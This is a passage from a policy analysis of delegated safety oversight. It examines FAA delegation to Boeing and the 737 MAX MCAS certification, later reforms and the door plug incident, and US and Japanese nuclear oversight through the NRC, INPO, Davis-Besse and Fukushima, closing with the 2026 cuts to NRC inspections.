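The panel counted 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. There were more than 60 representatives for each engineer, and the engineers did certification work as well as oversight. The panel noted that the office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience.

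### The push to delegate more

Congress encouraged the FAA to rely more on ODA. A 2012 law required the agency to work with industry on improving certification. The FAA set up a committee, which recommended letting companies certify noise and emissions and approve instructions for keeping aircraft airworthy in service, and by 2017 the FAA had made these changes. Ali Bahrami, the FAA manager who co-chaired the committee with a Boeing employee, was a vice-president of the manufacturers' trade association by 2016 and later returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety. His career shows how closely the agency and the industry worked together, but it is not evidence of misconduct, and few people outside the industry understand certification well.

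The Department of Transportation's inspector general warned in November 2011 that some FAA offices did not deal effectively with poorly performing ODA staff. In 2015 he reported that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to oversee ODA. Its inspectors also lacked the guidance, tools and data to focus on the greatest risks, so many of their findings concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. Representatives did much of the certification work at suppliers' factories, about a quarter of them overseas, with little or no FAA oversight.

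By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, mostly over failures to correct known problems or keep them from recurring. In a settlement that December, Boeing paid $12 million and risked $24 million more if it broke the terms. The agreement included a condition that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA programme "will not advocate" for the company, which would have been unnecessary if they had been acting only for the FAA. The fines were a weak deterrent because Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit between 2010 and 2015.

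Three unions representing FAA staff objected to a further reorganisation in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. They wrote that the plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent, and that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but their warning about late audits was reasonable. An auditor who samples finished paperwork is less likely to notice a dangerous assumption than an engineer who discusses the design while it is still changing.

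Congress turned back toward delegation in October 2018, the month of the first crash. A new law required the FAA to set targets for faster certification and to make full use of delegation. It also created an advisory committee and required the FAA to assess its staffing. But an agency that lacks engineers can meet a speed target most easily by delegating more.

### MCAS from design to certificate

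Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012. The aircraft's engines were larger and sat farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some flight conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

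The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb. A pilot could trim the nose back up, but the software would reset after five seconds and push it down again. Pilots could stop this by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches if they recognised the problem in time, but most did not know that MCAS existed.

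In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as part of an existing trim function, because a new function could bring higher costs and "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with this approach. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative told the FAA the reason for it.

In March 2016, after the first test flights, Boeing changed the design of MCAS to give it more power over the stabiliser. Several of the tests were not repeated after the change. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance is based on pilots reacting within four seconds. Boeing did not disclose the test result, and no rule required it to.

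In June 2016 Boeing engineers asked whether faulty sensor data could trigger MCAS and whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. The same combination of faults caused the first crash more than two years later. An authorised representative raised both concerns inside the company in 2016, but his colleagues dismissed them or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not report them to the FAA. The House investigators attribute several such omissions to the lack of any duty to pass the information on.

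Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the project's 87 tasks (32 per cent), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 per cent). The tasks were not equally important, so these percentages don't measure how much of the safety judgement the FAA gave up. More tellingly, in September 2016, six months after the redesign, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic. It had initially kept the MCAS system safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too. FAA officials had explained ODA as a way to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new and critical features for the agency's own engineers. MCAS was new, and it could move a major control surface without a pilot's command.

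The FAA issued the amended type certificate on 8 March 2017. Some of its officials had received a limited description of MCAS, but the agency did not get a full account of how the software worked until January 2019. Lion Air flight 610 had already crashed into the Java Sea, on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

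The FAA responded by ordering operators to add a procedure to the flight manual. In its risk analysis, the agency estimated 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its limit of one death per ten million. It also estimated roughly 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. Officials judged that the new procedure would reduce the risk enough until July 2019. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people, after another false reading and four activations of MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and others had done so.

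### The survey on undue pressure

The FAA had found evidence of undue pressure on members of Boeing's ODA unit, and in November 2016 the company surveyed them about it. More than 520 took part. The survey asked about "perceived" or "potential" undue pressure, so the answers do not establish that managers broke a rule. About 200 people (39 per cent) reported experiencing such pressure, 80 per cent of them in more than one situation. Of all respondents, 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting pressure. According to Elias, a quarter had felt pressure from people outside their direct line of management.

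Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later told Congress that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Both results can be true, because an employee may know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Respondents commented on heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role, in which the same person might advise on a design for Boeing and judge it for the FAA.

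The survey has limits as evidence about the MAX. It covered representatives across Boeing's ODA unit, and if the unit was then as large as in 2019, only about a third of them answered. People who had felt pressure may have been more willing to reply, or more afraid to. Feeling pressure also does not show that anyone signed a false finding. Still, roughly 200 people whose job was to act for the regulator had told their employer that they felt pressure.

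Boeing's ODA unit carried out seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019 and found no violations of FAA rules on undue pressure, though one audit recorded doubts that the reporting process would protect the people who used it. The FAA opened a formal compliance action against Boeing in November 2018 over five allegations of interference, conflicting duties and pressure.

The FAA's own staff also came under pressure, so keeping more decisions at the agency would not, on its own, have protected those decisions from the industry's influence. The House investigators describe two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, one over the MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 54 per cent of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that the agency did not delegate appropriately.

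### Two verdicts on one certification

The House majority staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and endangered the public. They called the oversight of Boeing grossly insufficient and attributed this to regulatory capture. In a February 2021 audit, the inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. He blamed weaknesses in that process and its guidance for a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, and found that Boeing's ODA staff lacked adequate independence.

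These conclusions differ less than they appear to. The House staff accepted that the MAX might have complied with the rules, but argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed how badly the rules needed repair. If the inspector general is right, stricter enforcement of the existing process would probably not have been enough, because the rules allowed Boeing to describe MCAS narrowly, the FAA to delegate its review, and a representative to keep a serious concern inside the company.

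It is harder to say whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault had they kept the work. The House investigators thought that engineers who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower other controls. The FAA's own review in early 2019 gives some reason for doubt. The reviewers had the full details, and one crash had already happened, but their draft report still found Boeing's actions compliant. However, they were checking whether Boeing had met the rules, a narrower question than whether the design was safe, and the FAA had already decided separately that the software needed changing.

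Complying with the certification process did not protect Boeing from a charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 the company accepted a deferred prosecution agreement on that charge, with a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

### The 2020 reform act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It left delegation in place but changed the conditions on it. Elias sets out the provisions, of which these bear most directly on the company's representatives and their supervisors:

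- Appointment. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to review every person a company nominates to its ODA unit and accept or reject them within 30 days. A nominee may start work provisionally if the company has approved safeguards. If the FAA then rejects the nominee, it must review all the delegated work that person did.
- Interference. Supervisors at makers of large airliners may not harass or threaten a representative, or assign other duties that get in the way of the delegated work. The company must investigate complaints and report them to the FAA, along with the outcome.
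- Communication. The FAA must assign safety advisers to the ODA units of large airliner and engine makers. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid representatives to talk to them. The advisers have continuing contact with the people they oversee, much as embedded evaluators at AI companies are meant to.
- Limits on delegation. The FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind a design before it delegates findings of compliance or system safety assessments.
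- Disclosure. Manufacturers must give the FAA details of safety-critical systems, including how automated controls can fail, and must update them as they learn more. A company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.
- Audits. The FAA must audit each ODA unit at least every seven years, in addition to regular inspections. A panel of 24 experts had to review the ODAs of airliner manufacturers, after which the FAA could restrict or end an authorisation.
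- The FAA's own incentives. The act repealed the 2018 provisions on targets for faster certification and banned bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. It also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts.
- Appeals. A manufacturer that disputes an FAA decision must use a formal process, and FAA staff may not discuss the appeal privately with the company while it is under way.

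Several of these clauses address specific failures in the MAX certification. If they had applied in 2016, the representative worried about repeated activation could have spoken to an FAA adviser, and Boeing would have had to explain how MCAS could fail. But the clauses don't require employees to raise concerns, and one who fears losing a promotion may still stay quiet.

Another provision requires a team of government experts to advise on every new type certificate for an airliner. It would not have covered the MAX, which had an amended certificate. For amendments, the act instead directed the FAA to require a safety assessment of each significant change, based on realistic estimates of how quickly pilots react.

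The act did not change who pays the representatives, who must still be employees, contractors or consultants of the company, or employees of its suppliers. The inspector general warned in 2021 that the reforms might not fully deal with undue pressure. The expert panel reached a similar conclusion in its February 2024 report. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

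### The door plug and the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. NTSB investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

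This was a production failure that can't be attributed simply to more delegation. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so government inspectors were responsible for the last check on this aircraft. By then, the cabin lining probably hid the place where the bolts should have been. An inspector would have needed to see the work while the plug was open or find a record that somebody had opened it.

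The FAA limited Boeing's production after the accident and increased its inspections. It had also taken back airworthiness certification for the 787 in 2022 because of quality problems. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that it would return part of the certification work to Boeing. From 29 September, the two would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends in quality and check that employees could report problems without fear.

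On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) said that Boeing could resume issuing the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. It explained that findings about production quality over the previous eight months had been comparable in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. It promised to continue inspections, audits and monitoring of the production system.

Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors was a better test than returning the work to Boeing and waiting for problems to appear. Both groups checked aircraft from the same production lines over the same months, so gradual improvement in the factory would not have favoured either much. If Boeing's inspectors had routinely missed obvious defects, the FAA might well have seen fewer findings in Boeing's weeks.

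But everybody knew the schedule in advance. Boeing's inspectors knew when their results would count and that the company wanted its authority back, so they had good reason to be careful during the trial. Their care then is weak evidence of how careful they will be in a busy month three years later. Managers could also, in principle, have influenced which aircraft were ready in which week. Assigning aircraft at random, and announcing the assignments only at the last moment, would have prevented that.

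The FAA also did not describe a second inspection of the same aircraft. In such a back-check, an FAA inspector would have re-examined some of the aircraft Boeing had just passed and could have caught individual mistakes. These mistakes can go unnoticed when the two sides report similar totals, because each side may miss different defects or both may miss the same ones.

Rare defects also make the two sides hard to compare. Suppose one aircraft in 500 has a dangerous fault, and each side certifies 200. Each group has about a two in three chance of containing no such aircraft, so the comparison could easily show no difference even if one side would never notice the fault. The FAA did not publish the number of aircraft, the number of findings, or how close the results had to be to count as comparable.

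The comparison therefore modestly supports letting Boeing issue the final certificates under close supervision. It does not show whether Boeing's employees can judge a new design independently, which was the problem with MCAS. The FAA's stronger argument is that its inspectors are more useful watching assembly, where they are more likely to notice an unrecorded repair than when signing for a finished aircraft.

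### The case for delegation

The usual argument for delegation, that regulators have limited staff, applies strongly to the FAA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019), the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and a budget of about $240 million to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. The agency asked in 2007 for the power to charge certification fees, as drug regulators do, but Congress had not granted it. Delegation also lets certification work continue during government shutdowns.

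Expertise is a better argument for delegation than cost, because the engineers who know most about a new flight control system usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason. In January 2020 a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation found delegation appropriate and effective, though it wanted representatives to have complete independence when they acted for the FAA. It also concluded that certifying the 737 MAX as a completely new type would not have made it safer.

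Supporters of delegation can point to an exceptional safety record. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating 10.5 to 11 million flights a year. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. Delegation was widespread throughout this period. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

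This record makes it hard to argue that delegation usually produces dangerous aircraft. It is weaker evidence that delegation, or ODA in particular, made flying safer. Pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and better engines all affect the death rate, and many of the aircraft in service received their type certificates before ODA began. The figures also cover only American airlines, so they leave out the worst failure of American certification in the period, because both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The collision ended the long run of years without a major American airline disaster, but it was not a failure of aircraft certification.

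The House investigators also thought that the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent and encouraged them to treat compliance as safety. Delegation had also gone further at Boeing than elsewhere. The FAA initially let the company's ODA unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how each requirement will be met. The international panel did not see this practice as widespread among other ODA holders. A regulator can use a manufacturer's expertise without letting it approve its own certification plans.

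### Outside audits of airlines

Airlines, unlike aircraft makers, undergo a true third-party audit. Their main trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Auditors from outside the airline check its flight operations, maintenance and other activities against common standards, normally every two years, and the airline must correct any failure to meet a mandatory standard to stay on a public register. IATA requires its members to be registered, and many airlines expect the same of partners whose flights they sell, so a large international carrier can hardly refuse. Unlike Boeing's representatives, the auditors do not depend on the company they examine for a salary or promotion. They still have conflicts of interest, because airlines have traditionally hired and paid the audit firm themselves, and the airlines'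 own association sets the standards. IATA reports lower accident rates among registered airlines, though well-run airlines may be more likely to join. IOSA examines how an airline operates its aircraft, not how the manufacturer designed them, so it offered no protection against the fault in MCAS.

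## Nuclear power since 1979 and inspection by industry peers

Two organizations separately inspect American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, checks whether a plant meets legal requirements. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners founded and govern, checks how well the plant is run. The arrangement dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

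The type of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and the operators found the fault in time. Nobody passed a clear warning on to Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to spread such warnings.

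In March 2026, Bradley Crowell, one of the NRC's five commissioners, recalled in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the agency had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running.

### Resident inspectors and the colour grades

The NRC began posting resident inspectors to some plants in 1978 and extended the practice to all of them after the accident. Resident inspectors work full time from an office at the plant. They tour the equipment, watch tests and repairs, and read the owner's records of its own problems. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Owners pay for much of this through fees, but unlike shipowners, who can change classification societies, they cannot choose the inspector or move to another regulator.

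Since April 2000 the NRC has organised these inspections under its Reactor Oversight Process. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), critics had found the previous system inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. The new process directs inspectors towards the equipment and activities that most affect the risk of an accident. When inspectors find a fault that is more than minor, the NRC grades it by its effect on risk: green for very low significance, then white, yellow and red as the risk rises. It applies the same colours to statistics that owners report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Every plant receives a baseline set of inspections, and plants with worse grades receive more.

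The baseline began at about 2,165 inspection hours a year for each site. It peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, by Crowell's account, and had fallen to 2,012 before the 2026 cuts. The grades help the NRC spend those hours where the known risk is greatest, but inspectors can only grade faults they have recognised.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO visits a plant roughly every two years and measures it against the industry's best practice, which is more demanding than the law. In May 2021 IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union branch with members at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, told them about a visit that had just ended. Its account illustrates most of the usual steps:

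1. Before the visit, INPO studies the plant's operating data, which members supply continuously.
2. INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. Nine Mile Point received 20 evaluators.
3. For about two weeks, the evaluators watch people work. At Nine Mile Point they followed jobs in every group on the site. Evaluators also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies.
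4. The team discusses its observations with the plant's staff and presents preliminary findings at an exit meeting. Nine Mile Point heard of five strengths and two areas for improvement.
5. INPO gives the plant an overall grade, with 1 the best. The union described a scale from 1 to 4, whereas older accounts give five grades. Nine Mile Point held a 2 and hoped for a 1.
6. The company receives a final report, here a month or more after the visit, and answers with a plan to correct the weaknesses. INPO checks the results later.
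7. At a private annual conference, INPO's president presents the grades to the chief executives of all the member companies. An executive whose plant did badly has to sit among competitors and colleagues who know it.

The format of INPO's evaluations varies. In a pilot at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, the full team spent one week on site and a second at INPO's offices in Atlanta, where it reviewed material and started the report. A smaller team then returned to the plant for a third week to validate the findings (USA Communications, *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island*, 2019).

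INPO is separate from the plants it evaluates, but the companies it evaluates control it collectively. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of twelve chief executives and two presidents from member utilities, who also elect INPO's president. No single owner can replace INPO's evaluators, so auditor shopping is harder than in shipping, but nothing prevents the members from becoming lenient together.

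NRC chairman Ho Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Those effects are hard to separate from other changes after 1979, including the NRC's own stricter inspection.

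### Voluntary membership that owners can hardly refuse

No law requires utilities to join INPO, but every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, partly because of insurance. The NRC requires owners to carry more than $1 billion of property insurance for each site, if they can get it. Most buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The insurers of factory boilers sent their own inspectors, whereas this insurer relies largely on a body that its customers govern. But those customers also own the insurer, so they share the cost of one another's accidents.

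Training gives owners another reason to stay in INPO, because the NRC accepts training programmes that INPO has accredited instead of examining each one itself. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Membership is an audit mandate in practice, though not in law, because an owner who left would have to satisfy the NRC some other way, find other insurance and explain to the rest of the industry why it no longer wanted its peers to look at its plant.

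These pressures work less well on a company that does not yet have a plant to insure. Camacho found that only one of nine start-ups in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join in 2026. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. INPO replied that it had 11 reactor suppliers in the programme and was in talks with 12 more companies, and that together these made up most of the leading developers.

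### The argument of "Hostages of Each Other"

In "Hostages of Each Other" (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why companies would pay for such an intrusive inspection of themselves. He argued that after Three Mile Island, owners understood that the public and politicians would not distinguish a good utility from a bad one, and that a second serious accident anywhere might close every plant. Each owner therefore had a stake in how the worst-run plant in the country was managed, and INPO gave the owners a way to identify that plant and put pressure on its management.

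Rees did not think peer pressure was enough by itself. In his main example, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. INPO's president told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives soon left.

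Part of Rees's premise is literally true, because federal law makes reactor owners share the cost of a disaster. If the damage to the public exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it, every owner must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor at the rates set in 2023. The political part is also plausible. Camacho notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany's decision to give up nuclear power, although cheap natural gas was also making new American reactors hard to justify.

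A shared fate does not by itself stop owners from cutting corners, because an owner who postpones a repair keeps all of the savings but bears only part of the losses from an accident. The other owners have to see the danger in time and be willing to confront a colleague. In 1979 the owners were a small group of established companies, most of them regional monopolies that lost nothing by sharing what they knew. Start-ups that compete for the same investors have more to lose by sharing, and so do AI companies. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI companies from voluntary safety schemes in nuclear power and aviation.

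Because trouble at one nuclear plant can frighten the public about all of them, owners have a reason to keep faults private as well as to correct them.

### Confidential reports

INPO does not publish its evaluations or grades. NRC inspectors may read a plant's report, but they don't release it. In 1992 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by a consumer group, that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, because INPO did not customarily make them public.

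The argument for keeping peer evaluations secret is that people speak more candidly. A control-room supervisor may admit a near miss to a visitor from another plant if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Evaluators can also write that a plant complies with the law but is mediocre, which a regulator often can't, and executives can hear this without first consulting lawyers. Publication would probably make the reports blander and lead managers to put more effort into negotiating the wording.

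But outsiders then have no good way to judge INPO. They can't compare its grades with later accidents, see whether it repeats the same criticism for ten years, or tell whether its standards have slipped. Grades occasionally leak, as when the Nine Mile Point union told its members the plant's grade, but not often enough to give outsiders the record they would need. A regulator that publishes its own findings can make up for some of this secrecy, so INPO is more valuable alongside such a regulator than alone.

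### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Both layers failed at Davis-Besse, the plant that had come close to disaster in 1977. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Tubes that hold the control rod machinery pass through the steel lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. If a tube cracks, water leaks out and boils away, and the remaining acid can corrode the steel. The NRC had warned owners about this kind of corrosion in 1988.

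During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, workers at Davis-Besse photographed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor vessel head but did not remove all of them before the reactor restarted. Rust particles were also clogging air filters inside the building, so staff had to change the filters far more often than normal. Either sign might have prompted someone to look underneath the deposits.

In early 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes. The later events at Davis-Besse followed quickly:

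- August 2001: the NRC asked owners of susceptible reactors to inspect the tubes by 31 December or justify a delay. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling, planned for the end of March 2002.
- November 2001: NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy argued that the risk was low and offered extra precautions and an earlier shutdown.
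- December 2001: the NRC dropped the order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February 2002.
- March 2002: workers repairing a cracked tube found a cavity about the size of a football beside it. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

The lining was designed to resist rust, not to contain the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

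The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought that the NRC had come to demand proof of danger before closing a plant, when it should have asked whether the owner could show that the plant was safe. The agency's chairman rejected this and said staff had based the decision on safety. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the head and earlier inspections of it, which had made the staff's judgement harder. The company agreed to pay $28 million.

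The delay left people exposed to the risk for about six and a half more weeks, but the hole had already been growing for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion during those years but had not recognised their importance or fully reported them. The NRC had also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant a good performer. The plant's colour grades were green until somebody found the hole.

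INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse during the same period, but the corrosion continued, even though the owners' shared interest was as strong there as anywhere. Because the evaluations are confidential, the public cannot tell whether the evaluators missed the deposits or criticised the plant for them and were ignored.

### TEPCO, Fukushima and a captured regulator

An accident at one Japanese nuclear company could also hurt the others. In August 2002, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency announced that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appeared to have falsified inspection records in 29 cases since the late 1980s, some of them to hide cracks in reactor parts. Many of the false records came from the company's own inspections, on which the government relied. In 1991 and 1992, TEPCO's staff also cheated on a government leak test by secretly pumping air into a reactor's containment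 building at Fukushima Daiichi.

In July 2000, a contractor's engineer wrote to the government about falsified records at TEPCO. Officials took two years to make the matter public, and they let TEPCO learn who he was. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. The regulator stayed inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

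On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and its direct causes were foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could knock out all electrical power. The regulator neither required a remedy nor told the public. The commission described the relationship between the companies and the regulator as regulatory capture, in which the companies knew more than their regulators and used this to delay or soften new rules.

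The commission's findings are better evidence that the regulator was captured than that an independent one would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to evacuees. The judges reasoned that a sea wall designed for the tsunami experts had forecast would probably not have kept out the much larger one that struck. The decision concerned legal causation and did not clear the regulator of the commission's criticism. A demanding regulator might also have required watertight rooms or generators on higher ground, as one dissenting judge argued.

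The Fukushima accident endangered the whole industry, as Rees would have predicted, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan was offline. The other companies had been aware of that danger but had not policed TEPCO effectively, and the regulator was too weak to do so.

### The 2025 order and the cuts that followed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up reactor licensing and have the NRC rewrite most of its rules. One clause required the agency to revise its oversight of existing plants to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. Congress had already asked for more efficient inspections in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In 2019, Power Technology reported on NRC staff proposals to cut inspection samples, which House Democrats criticised.

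The NRC made the first change on 1 July 2025, when it told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of samples in each inspection. They had normally aimed for an average number. In February 2026 the staff proposed a much larger revision. Together with the earlier changes and a separate plan for security, it would reduce direct inspection by 38 per cent. A site with two reactors would go from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

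The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March 2026, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) shows that they changed two important parts. The staff wanted to end a team inspection of how well owners find and fix their own problems, but the commissioners kept a smaller version. They also reduced engineering inspections, which look for hidden design faults and equipment close to failure, well below what the staff had proposed.

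| Inspection | Before | Staff proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every year | 175 hours every three years |
| Owner's handling of problems | Team of four, every two years | No regular team inspection | Team of two, every three years |
| Emergency planning, main procedures | Every year | Every two years | Every two years |
| Resident inspectors | At least two a site | At least two a site | At least two a site |

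Engineering inspection therefore falls to an average of about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the earlier figure. The smaller problem-handling inspection adds back about 35 hours a year, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* by the NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy. On these numbers, the commissioners' two amendments remove about 80 hours a year beyond what the staff proposed, though the agency continued to announce a cut of 38 per cent.

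Resident inspectors keep their posts but take on work that regional specialists used to do, and the commissioners ordered extra training for this. Seven of the residents' offices were already short-staffed in 2025, with less than 90 per cent of posts filled, although the NRC said this was an improvement on previous years.

A second vote, on 3 April, cut the resources for security inspections by about half, according to the NRC (2026). The NRC has long led mock attacks on plants to test their guards, but by 2028 plant owners will lead these exercises while the NRC observes (American Nuclear Society, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

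### The case for fewer inspections

The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has hardly changed. The number of events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s. Inspectors made about 70 per cent fewer findings graded white or worse in the decade from 2015 than in the years before, though the staff attributed some of the decline to a change in how the NRC grades security problems. Owners have also added backup equipment and improved maintenance. The staff concluded that inspectors were spending many hours on subjects where they rarely found anything important.

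The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, makes a similar case in *Accelerating NRC Reform Industry Recommendations*, arguing that modern oversight would improve safety by directing resources towards the issues that pose the most risk. The argument has some merit, because an inspection also occupies engineers who might otherwise be maintaining the plant.

Crowell called the claim of roughly constant hours somewhat misleading because it left out the peak near 2,400. His correction helps the NRC's case in one respect, since hours fell by about 16 per cent from that peak and the trends in serious events and findings stayed favourable. But the next cut is more than twice as large, and good results under regular inspection are not evidence of what would happen with much less of it. Owners may have performed well partly because they expected to be inspected.

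In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Marzano objected to judging engineering inspections by how serious their findings are. He wrote that the inspections are meant to discover how close equipment is to failing, so most findings should be minor. He and Crowell wanted to keep the inspections annual. Both voted before the NRC had finished reviewing an engineering programme it introduced in 2023. The commissioners suspended that review and ordered another, to take place two years after the new programme begins.

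Davis-Besse gives the objection some support. The plant's good reputation led to less scrutiny, and its indicators stayed green while acid ate through the reactor lid. The 2026 plan largely preserves the inspection of reactor components during refuelling, but it reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, based on industry performance and a survey. This may be reasonable, since owners now know exactly what to look for, but such cuts are also how a lesson can be forgotten after two decades without a repeat.

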